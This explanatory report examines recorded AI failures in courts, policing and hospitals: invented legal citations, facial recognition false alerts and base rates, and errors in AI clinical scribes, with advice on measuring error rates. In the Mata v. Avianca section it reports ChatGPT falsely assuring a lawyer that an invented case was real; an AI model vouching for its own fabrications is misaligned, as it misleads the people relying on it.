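# AI in courts, hospitals and policing: recorded failures, and how to roll a tool out in stages with fallbacks

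## The tools, and how their failures are counted

Courts, hospitals and police forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that their staff once did themselves. Lawyers and judges use it to draft documents, doctors to write up consultations and identify patients who may be getting worse, and police officers to match faces and write reports. Much of this work is routine, but the mistakes affect people who had no say in choosing the tool. Judges have withdrawn rulings that cited nonexistent cases, false details have entered medical records, and police have arrested people whom software wrongly matched to a photograph.

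An institution can switch such a tool on for everyone at once or introduce it through a staged rollout. In a staged rollout, each step is larger than the last, and the institution uses measured results to decide whether to take the next one. Either way, it needs a fallback, which is the procedure that takes over when the tool fails, gives no answer or is off. The fallback includes a way to correct wrong results. Planning a staged rollout or a fallback requires a rough idea of how often the tool goes wrong, and the published figures are easy to misread.

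### What the tools do

Some tools write text. A lawyer asks a chatbot for a draft argument with supporting cases. An ambient scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, and a similar product drafts a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. These tools can invent things, such as a court case that does not exist or a symptom nobody mentioned, which is usually called hallucination. They can also leave out something that belonged in the document. Such an omission is harder to spot than an invented case, which a checker can look up, because the checker has to remember what happened or go back to the recording.

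Other tools match or detect. In litigation they find the few e-mails among many that are relevant to a dispute, and in hospitals they mark possible tumours on scans. Police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing cameras in a public place with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software turns each face into a numerical template and gives a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the templates on the list, according to POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alert, and a nearby officer compares the two images and decides whether to speak to the person.

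Predictive tools estimate how likely a future event is, such as a defendant missing a court date, a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or a burglary on a given street. Their accuracy is hard to measure because people can act on a correct warning and prevent the event, which makes the warning look wrong.

### The basic measures

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. A warning tool raises an alert on 100 patients, and 16 of them have sepsis. The other 84 alerts are false positives, cases the tool flagged wrongly. The four patients with sepsis whom it missed are false negatives. The tool's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are right, is 16 out of 100, or 16%. The base rate, the share of all cases examined that are true cases, is 20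 out of 1,000, or 2%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool catches four cases in five, even though five in six of the alarms that nurses get on the ward are false. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four missed patients but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

### Known cases and rates

Much of what the public knows about these tools comes from collections of filings with invented citations, wrongful arrests and bad clinical notes. These collections prove that a failure can happen, and often show how, but they don't give a failure rate. They include only the errors that somebody caught and made public, and nobody knows how many documents lawyers drafted with AI without incident. If the number of recorded filings with invented citations doubles in a year, the tools may have got worse, but it's also possible that twice as many lawyers are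 using them or that judges have begun to check citations.

Even complete counts of failures mislead without a denominator. Police in Western Australia had nine incorrect alerts in a five-month trial of live facial recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) had ten in a year. The Australian cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the London ones 3,147,436, so the Australian rate was about twice as high, at 6.5 false alerts per million faces against 3.2. With only nineteen false alerts in total, that difference could be due to chance.

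A clean record on a small sample has the same weakness. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reported that a trial at the port of Holyhead in Wales produced no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces. By a statistical rule of thumb, when something has happened zero times in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by n, which here is 0.04%. Holyhead therefore met its target of 0.1%, but its true rate of incorrect alerts could still be more than a hundred times the Met's.

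So anyone who is handed a failure figure, whether by a vendor or by a campaign group, has some questions to put to it:

- Out of how many, and how many of what? Errors per face scanned, per alert and per arrest are very different numbers.
- At what setting? The threshold moves both kinds of error, and scores do not carry over between products. POST cites tests of one police system at 0.8, while London's live cameras work at 0.6 or a little above.
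- How serious was the error? A false alert in the street may end in a short conversation, whereas wrong matches in searches of still images have ended in a cell.
- Compared with what? People make mistakes in the same job without the tool, and a figure for the tool alone leaves open whether bringing it in helps.
- Which version of the tool? Vendors update their products, and last year's test may describe software that nobody runs any more.
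- Who counted? Vendors and users have an interest in the answer, and an error that nobody noticed is in nobody's count.

### Two police forces, one error rate

The Met publishes enough about live facial recognition to answer most of these questions for that tool. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which summarises the force's annual report, says that deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests and puts the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned. POST reports that there were 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts were therefore about 0.0003% of faces scanned and 0.48% of alerts, or one in 208.

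Both percentages are correct. The smaller one describes the risk to a person walking past the camera. An officer holding the handset needs the larger one, which corresponds to a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of about 99.5%. British Transport Police (BTP), the force for the railways, seems to have mixed the two up before its own pilot. In its list of frequently asked questions, BTP describes the Met's experience as "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions being incorrect". The Met's system made far fewer than 230,000 recognitions in the ordinary sense of the word, so the figure only makes sense as a count of faces scanned.

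A true alert means that the face belonged to someone on the watchlist. Fewer than half of the true alerts ended in arrest. The list includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders, whom officers may check and let go.

According to the Metropolitan Police, officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody on a false alert. That is a good result, though the length of a stop is not the only measure of its seriousness. Shaun Thompson, whom a camera misidentified in February 2024, before the reporting year began, called his stop "intimidating" and "aggressive" in an interview cited in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

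The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, also uses the per-face measure in its national guidance. It advises that false alerts should be 0.1% or less of the people who pass the camera. This is a loose limit, because at exactly 0.1% the Met's cameras would have raised about 3,150 false alerts alongside the 2,067 true ones, and three alerts in five would have been wrong.

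The British Transport Police (BTP) pilot ran from February to July 2026 on London station concourses. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. By the end, after 18 deployments, they had scanned more than half a million faces with no further alerts. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, gives the cost as £320,786 for equipment hire and police staffing. The force had by then extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026).

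One false alert in 330,000 faces is 0.0003%, practically the same as the Met's rate. Using the final total of faces, the rate is about 0.0002%, but because it is based on a single false alert, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Despite the similar rates, nearly every Met alert was right, while the only BTP alert was wrong.

The base rate accounts for this. If b is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, s the sensitivity, and f the share of everyone else who set off a false alert, then:

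positive predictive value = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table holds f at the Met's 3.2 per million and assumes, for illustration, that the cameras pick up 90% of the listed people who pass. Only the number of listed people changes.

| Listed people per million faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 657 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 3.2 | 97% |
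| 10 | 9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0% |

The top row reproduces the Met's results for the year, and BTP belongs near the bottom. At the Met's rate, half a million faces would have produced about 330 correct alerts. BTP got none, and by the Holyhead rule of thumb its true rate of correct alerts was probably below 6 per million, about a hundredth of the Met's.

A high threshold can't be the main reason the figure is so low. Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026) quotes a BTP spokesperson as saying the force had set "a deliberately high threshold". BTP's setting was 0.64, but *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of each deployment up to mid-October, lists the same setting every time. On 15 April, the Met scanned 26,343 faces at King's Cross station at that threshold and got seven correct alerts and one false one.

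The watchlists differed much more. The Met's held around 18,000 people for most of 2026. According to the British Transport Police questions and answers, BTP listed only people of interest to BTP itself and used only custody photographs it already held. Jaffer reported that officers at the deployments made 13 arrests for offences such as theft and arrested four people wanted by other forces, none through a face match. The relevant base rate is how many *listed* people pass the cameras, which can depend as much on the list as on the crowd. The arrests are also the closest thing in the pilot to a comparison between the cameras and human officers.

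### The people the cameras missed

The figures so far count only alerts. A listed person who walks past without setting one off is missing from both forces' totals, because the system deletes the image at once. The Met's 99.5% would be the same whether its cameras found nine in ten of the listed people who passed or only one in ten. BTP's figures also don't rule out that a few people on its list passed unrecognised, so misses may explain part of the zero.

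The system can miss people on a watchlist for ordinary reasons. British Transport Police's *LFR Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) mentions custody photographs several years old, changes in appearance, make-up, facial hair, and shadows. POST adds crowding and partly hidden faces. Measuring sensitivity requires a test with known answers, in which the force puts volunteers on a watchlist, sends them past the camera, and counts how many the system finds. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) refers to a "Blue Watchlist" for testing performance, so the force has provided for something of this kind. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity result alongside the false alert rate, and for the threshold at which the force obtained it.

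The forces also count the alerts themselves. The Metropolitan Police log separates confirmed true alerts from several dozen listed as true but "unconfirmed", which presumably means that officers never established who the person was. Some rows do not add up. One for Bromley on 29 September shows seven alerts and four arrests, but no true or false alerts. One for Uxbridge two days later gives the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, when it should be 0.008%. These look like clerical errors and barely affect the overall results, but an outside auditor would have caught them.

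### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged were Black. In its report, quoted by the BBC, the Met attributes this to "a very small sample size" and says that the demographic imbalances are not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

Ten alerts are a small sample, but they still provide some evidence. The share of Black people among them should be compared with their share of the faces scanned, not of London's population, because the Met does not use its cameras equally across the city. The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 lists them at North End in Croydon more than two dozen times and outside Richmond station twice. If 30% of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 600 such years. At 40% it would happen about once in 80, and at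 50% once in 18. Chance and the choice of location plausibly explain the pattern only if roughly half of the people scanned were Black. This calculation overstates the case somewhat, because it treats the ten alerts as independent and tests a pattern that people had already noticed, but it still suggests a real imbalance.

It does not show the cause. The algorithm may confuse Black faces more often, or the watchlist may hold a large share of Black people, which gives a Black passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported on a 2023 test of the Met's system by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory found that false matches increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and affected Black subjects significantly more often. The Met uses a threshold of 0.6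 or higher and says the laboratory found the system balanced at that level. Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised the British government on the technology, replies that the laboratory's report does not support the Met's claims that the system is unbiased. Comparing groups is difficult at a high threshold because there are so few false matches.

So neither the eight-in-ten figure nor the lack of statistical significance establishes whether the software is biased. The Met's log for 2026 lists 17 more confirmed false alerts by mid-October, but not the ethnicity of the people concerned. Publishing their ethnicity, with an estimate of who walked past the cameras, would nearly triple the sample.

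## Errors in court filings, legal research and rulings

The evidence on AI errors in court comes from judges' decisions about mistakes that somebody caught and from researchers' tests of the tools on legal questions. The decisions show what happens when a check fails, and the tests give error rates, though mostly for software more than a year old. Nobody logs the documents that lawyers draft with AI the way the Met logs its camera deployments.

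### How an invented case reaches a judge

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers had a research subscription that did not cover the federal cases they wanted, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents, earlier decisions that support an argument. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. A language model working without a database writes whatever text is likely to follow a request. It can produce convincing false citations because real ones have a very regular form: two party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year.

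Some invented citations are partly correct, which makes them harder to spot. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at page 348 of that volume is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so someone who only checks that the number leads to a case will miss the error.

Next, nobody looks up the cited case. One of the *Mata* lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a summary of US court orders by the legal software company Vaquill AI. Often the person who signs a filing did not draft it, and each may assume that the other has checked it. In a case against Walmart in Wyoming, eight of nine cited cases did not exist, and two lawyers had signed the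 motions without reviewing them.

After a document is filed, the opposing side is the first reader with a reason to doubt it. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions the claimant had cited. The claimant's lawyers responded with copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In an Oregon appeal, opposing counsel pointed out invented cases in April 2025, but the lawyer responsible did not address the problem until the judges asked about it in November.

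If the opponent misses the error, the judge or the judge's law clerk (a junior lawyer who does research and drafting) has to find it. Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer are the least able to find such errors, because they have no access to the commercial databases and often don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

A fake opinion can keep circulating after a court has caught it. The judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then copied the fake opinion's full text into their databases, with working links to the citations inside it. They removed it within days, and both now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases.

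Checking that each cited case exists would have prevented the errors in *Mata*, but it would not prevent every error of this kind. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, most of the cases cited in the opening brief were real, but 21 of the 23 quotations from them were fabricated. The lawyer had written the drafts himself, asked ChatGPT to improve them, and filed the result without reading it.

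### A judge's order, a prosecutor's search and two careless sides

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. It also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and relied on declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

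The state's lawyers, who had just lost and so had reason to read the order closely, found the errors and reported them within two days. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case*, describes what followed. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that kept the original date, removed the first version from the public docket, and refused to restore it, calling the inaccuracies "clerical". The original survived in the record only because the state's lawyers attached a copy to a later motion. The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist, although the news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation the same month.

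Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft, and that the draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set aside the preliminary injunction he had gone on to issue and sent the case to another judge. It did so partly because of the inventions and partly because it found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It fined nobody and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The teachers' side lost its injunction fifteen months after the first order, and both sides now have to argue the case again.

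Citation-checking software would have caught only one of these errors, the nonexistent Fourth Circuit case. Somebody had to compare the order with the case file and the text of the law to find the invented parties, phrases and declarations.

In London, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in a case now reported as [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes the Guardian's November report. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation for relying on the precedent "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. The quoted passage doesn't include who noticed that the precedent was imaginary or what the mistake cost the other side.

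If the Guardian is right about the search, the AI answer came with an ordinary search engine, and this could happen without the prosecution service buying a research tool, piloting it or training anybody. A staged rollout that controls only approved tools will miss this kind of use, so a rule that someone must open every cited case has to cover all filings, including those that nobody thinks of as AI-assisted. The errors also make work for other lawyers. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, said in the same report that barristers now spend time checking whether the authorities in their case papers are real.

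The third case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, was a contract dispute over legal fees in another Mississippi federal court. Both sides' filings cited invented cases. The plaintiff's lawyer had used generative AI to draft, the city's lawyer had used an AI tool for research, and neither had verified the results. According to Vaquill AI's summary of the order of 8 June 2026, the judge fined the two lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in the district for two years. The judge also disqualified two local lawyers, who had not drafted or reviewed the filings, and fined them $1,000 each. The fines came to $8,000, and both the plaintiff and the city lost the lawyers who had been handling their case. The summary does not identify who first spotted the fakes.

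*Withers* also shows that courts cannot always rely on opposing lawyers to catch fake cases. Each side had an interest in exposing the other's, but a lawyer who does not look up the cases in their own brief is unlikely to look up those in someone else's. As more lawyers use these tools, more disputes will have lawyers on both sides who do not check their citations, and the court will have to check them.

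Court documents can also contain errors that a citation check would not find. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which again summarises a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

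### What the database counts

Most published numbers about invented citations come from Charlotin's database. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of this twentyfold increase in eighteen months comes from older decisions, which Charlotin has been adding as he finds them since he started the database in April 2025.

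A running total can only go up, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative. Robert reports that new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think the overall number of cases is very large.

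The fall may well be real, but the figures for the latest quarters are the least reliable. Courts take months to rule on a bad filing (the Oregon judges issued their decision in March 2026, eleven months after opposing counsel flagged the fakes), so a quarter's decisions partly reflect the tools in use a year earlier. More decisions from recent months will probably also turn up. On the other hand, lawyers' use of AI has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using the tools while fewer cases appear, cases per user have fallen faster than the raw count. More careful checking could also explain part of the drop, but Garner, who writes a column on language for the *ABA Journal*, points out that no bar survey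 tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

People representing themselves account for about three in five of the American cases. Of the 1,492 US decisions in the October data, Vaquill AI counted 885 involving a self-represented person and 587 involving a lawyer. US decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The lawyers who appear in the database mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 American cases and found that 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer. In the 34 cases where the tool was known, ChatGPT came up 18 times and Westlaw's AI products six times. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would dominate the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. Large firms also have more people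 who can catch an error before filing, so their small share of the cases doesn't show that they use AI safely.

The total is a minimum. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and an allegation alone is not normally enough. The total therefore misses cases where the opponent never checked, the parties settled, or the judge ignored the bad citation and decided on other grounds. Coverage also depends on access to court records, and is best for the United States, where they are easier to get. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October. Lee told the Guardian that these may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published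 judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

Even trained cataloguers get different totals. In the first week of June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library counted 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

None of these totals can be read as an error rate, because they lack a denominator. The nearest thing to a rate comes from Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park, who examined citations in millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived.

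If invented citations had become common enough to add a full percentage point to the defects, a sample of that size would probably have shown it, which helps put the alarm in proportion. The problem may still be significant, because the researchers found it very hard to tell AI inventions from human slips at scale, and AI tools might be reducing ordinary typing errors while adding inventions, leaving the total unchanged. They argue that courts should treat all bad citations alike, whether a person or an AI tool produced them. This is a strong argument, since the judge is misled either way. But they also observe that an imperfect citation often still leads the reader to the right case. An argument that rests on a wholly invented citation has no support.

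### How often research tools are wrong

Tests use a known set of questions, so their results can be given as error rates. The most cited test, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), covered three products that lawyers pay for: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of real legal documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The vendors had advertised this method as a way to eliminate made-up content, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

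The researchers wrote or adapted 162 questions and took 40 word for word from existing question sets. They registered all 202 publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on place or time, such as those about a point on which a court had recently changed its mind. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise, for example that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for somebody's solar panels.

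The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. This includes errors about real cases as well as invented ones. Westlaw's tool, for example, linked to a real Supreme Court decision but described it as holding the opposite of what it held. When asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by someone else. Refusals to answer and correct answers without a source counted as incomplete.

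| Tool, spring 2024 | Incomplete answers | Answers with a hallucination | Hallucinations as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI in the headline figures only because it failed to give a complete answer to most of the questions. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include something false. GPT-4, a general model working without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions.

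Grading the answers took legal judgment, and a fourth reader who regraded 48 of them without seeing the first marks agreed with those marks 85% of the time. The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, although the tools also did badly on the ordinary ones. The main limitation is the age of the products, which were tested between March and May 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the figures with caution for that reason, but articles from 2026 still cite the range of 17% to 33% as if it described current software.

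Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer test, *VLAIR*, in July 2025. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was right in substance and had no incorrect elements. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and the lawyers 69%. Scores dropped by 14 points on questions that covered several states.

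The human score is the most useful part of this test because it gives a baseline for the AI tools' error rate. The tools made errors in one answer out of five, while the lawyers made errors in three out of ten. However, the companies in the comparison were partly self-selected. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key players stayed out, and at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. The published scores do not include Lexis or Westlaw, so the test cannot show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved.

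A trial with 127 law students, also described by LLRX, came closer to testing how a tool affects finished work. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves real documents, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but included invented material. Both groups worked much faster than the students without AI.

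Free chatbots matter more for people without a lawyer, and their citation error rate has fallen and then risen again. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models, each once the default for free users, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. With the early GPT-3.5 models, about 25% were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were randomly distributed, roughly half of all ten-citation drafts from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one, compared with about one in eight from GPT-4o. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to look up.

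The same researchers tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in extracts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases. It found 84% of the errors, and in an earlier version of the test, reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, it caught every nonexistent case. It found only 53% of wrong page references. The paper's combined score also implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test had a planted error. Errors are less common in ordinary filings, so an even larger share of the flags would be false. A court could use such a checker to decide which citations a clerk checks first, but not to reject filings automatically.

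As of late 2026, AI tools seem to be inventing cases less often, at least those that search real documents, but they still misdescribe cases and alter quotations often enough that a person needs to check their work. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit refused to pay a court-appointed lawyer whose specialist legal research tool had produced three false quotations and misstated two real cases, though it had not invented any. More exact figures for today's products are hard to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research on legal AI, found that evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks, and describe particular tools at one moment. A law firm or court choosing a product should therefore test it on perhaps a hundred questions from its own past work to which it already knows the answers, and should give the same questions to a few colleagues who work without the tool.

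### Transcripts and translations

Transcription and translation software needs a different kind of test because there is no citation to look up. The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. It treats every word as equally important. If the software drops the "not" from "I did not sign it" in a 1,000-word statement, the error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the omission turns a denial into an admission.

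A court considering transcription or translation software should therefore test it on the court's own recordings, including those with local accents, interruptions and bad microphones, and count errors that change the meaning separately from other errors. Someone has to check transcripts against the audio. A qualified interpreter has to check translations, because the judge and the witness each understand only half of the exchange and can't tell when a translation is wrong.

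## Errors in clinical notes, warnings and diagnosis

Ambient scribes draft notes from medical visits. Like transcripts from court transcription software, these notes have no citations to look up, so measuring their errors requires either a recording of the visit or a doctor who remembers it. Published error rates depend heavily on which of the two the researchers used.

### What scribes get wrong

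UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, relied on its doctors' memory to find errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in summer 2024 in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe and graded 356 of the drafts. They looked for four types of error and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it). One type, "accidental inclusion", covers things people said during the visit that the scribe recorded wrongly, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

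| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly said the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. At that rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained an error this serious. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious.

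The omission figure is probably too low. The physicians were volunteers who graded their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight will not notice that the note leaves it out.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI scribes by playing them recordings of 14 simulated visits in a quiet room. It checked each note against a list of facts that two clinicians had said it should contain. On average, 26% of those facts were missing or wrong, and three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Error rates ranged from 17% for the best product to 46% for the worst, which was free. Only 36% of the facts were recorded correctly in all five notes, so a hospital can learn little about its own scribe from a test of a different one.

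The clinicians judged that, on average, three errors per visit could cause moderate to severe harm. In one simulated case, a patient had pneumonia with sepsis, and the doctor planned immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. In the free product's note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if an infection was confirmed.

The average note written by a person also contains at least one error and four omissions, according to an estimate cited in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a direct comparison by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American veterans. Eleven AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings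 of five staged primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

The human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with heavy background noise, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3. A medical news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) suggests the difference was statistically significant in three of the five visits. A clinic with noisy rooms, or where staff wear masks, should therefore test a scribe under those conditions before buying it.

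The VHA test doesn't show that a doctor with a scribe writes worse notes than a doctor without one. The Hospitalist points out that the clinicians were not working in a real clinic, where other patients would have been waiting. The raters also compared finished human notes with unedited machine drafts.

In Ontario, scribes made similar mistakes while the province was choosing which ones to approve. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) lists what they found in the notes from the 20 approved products:

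- Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented something, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed it.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

These are shares of products, not notes. All the vendors received the same recordings, so a single hard-to-hear drug name could account for all twelve drug errors. More worryingly, the errors had little effect on the approval decision. Accuracy made up 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

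The minister responsible replied that the errors arose in testing and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But the province approved the products that made those errors, and the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had read the note. The auditor recommended adding that requirement, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the government says it has already acted on some of the recommendations.

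AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's errors into the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a test with simulated visits, two scribes copied 11 and 12 of the interpreter's 20 errors. Of the ten errors in translating the patient's words, they copied eight and ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot spot these errors when reading the draft.

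### Summaries of existing records

Other tools summarise what is already in a patient's record. These summaries are harder to check, because the doctor reading them often did not witness the events they describe.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on a summary tool from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The researchers studied the tool across a system of seven hospitals. They built an automated checker that split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.8% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

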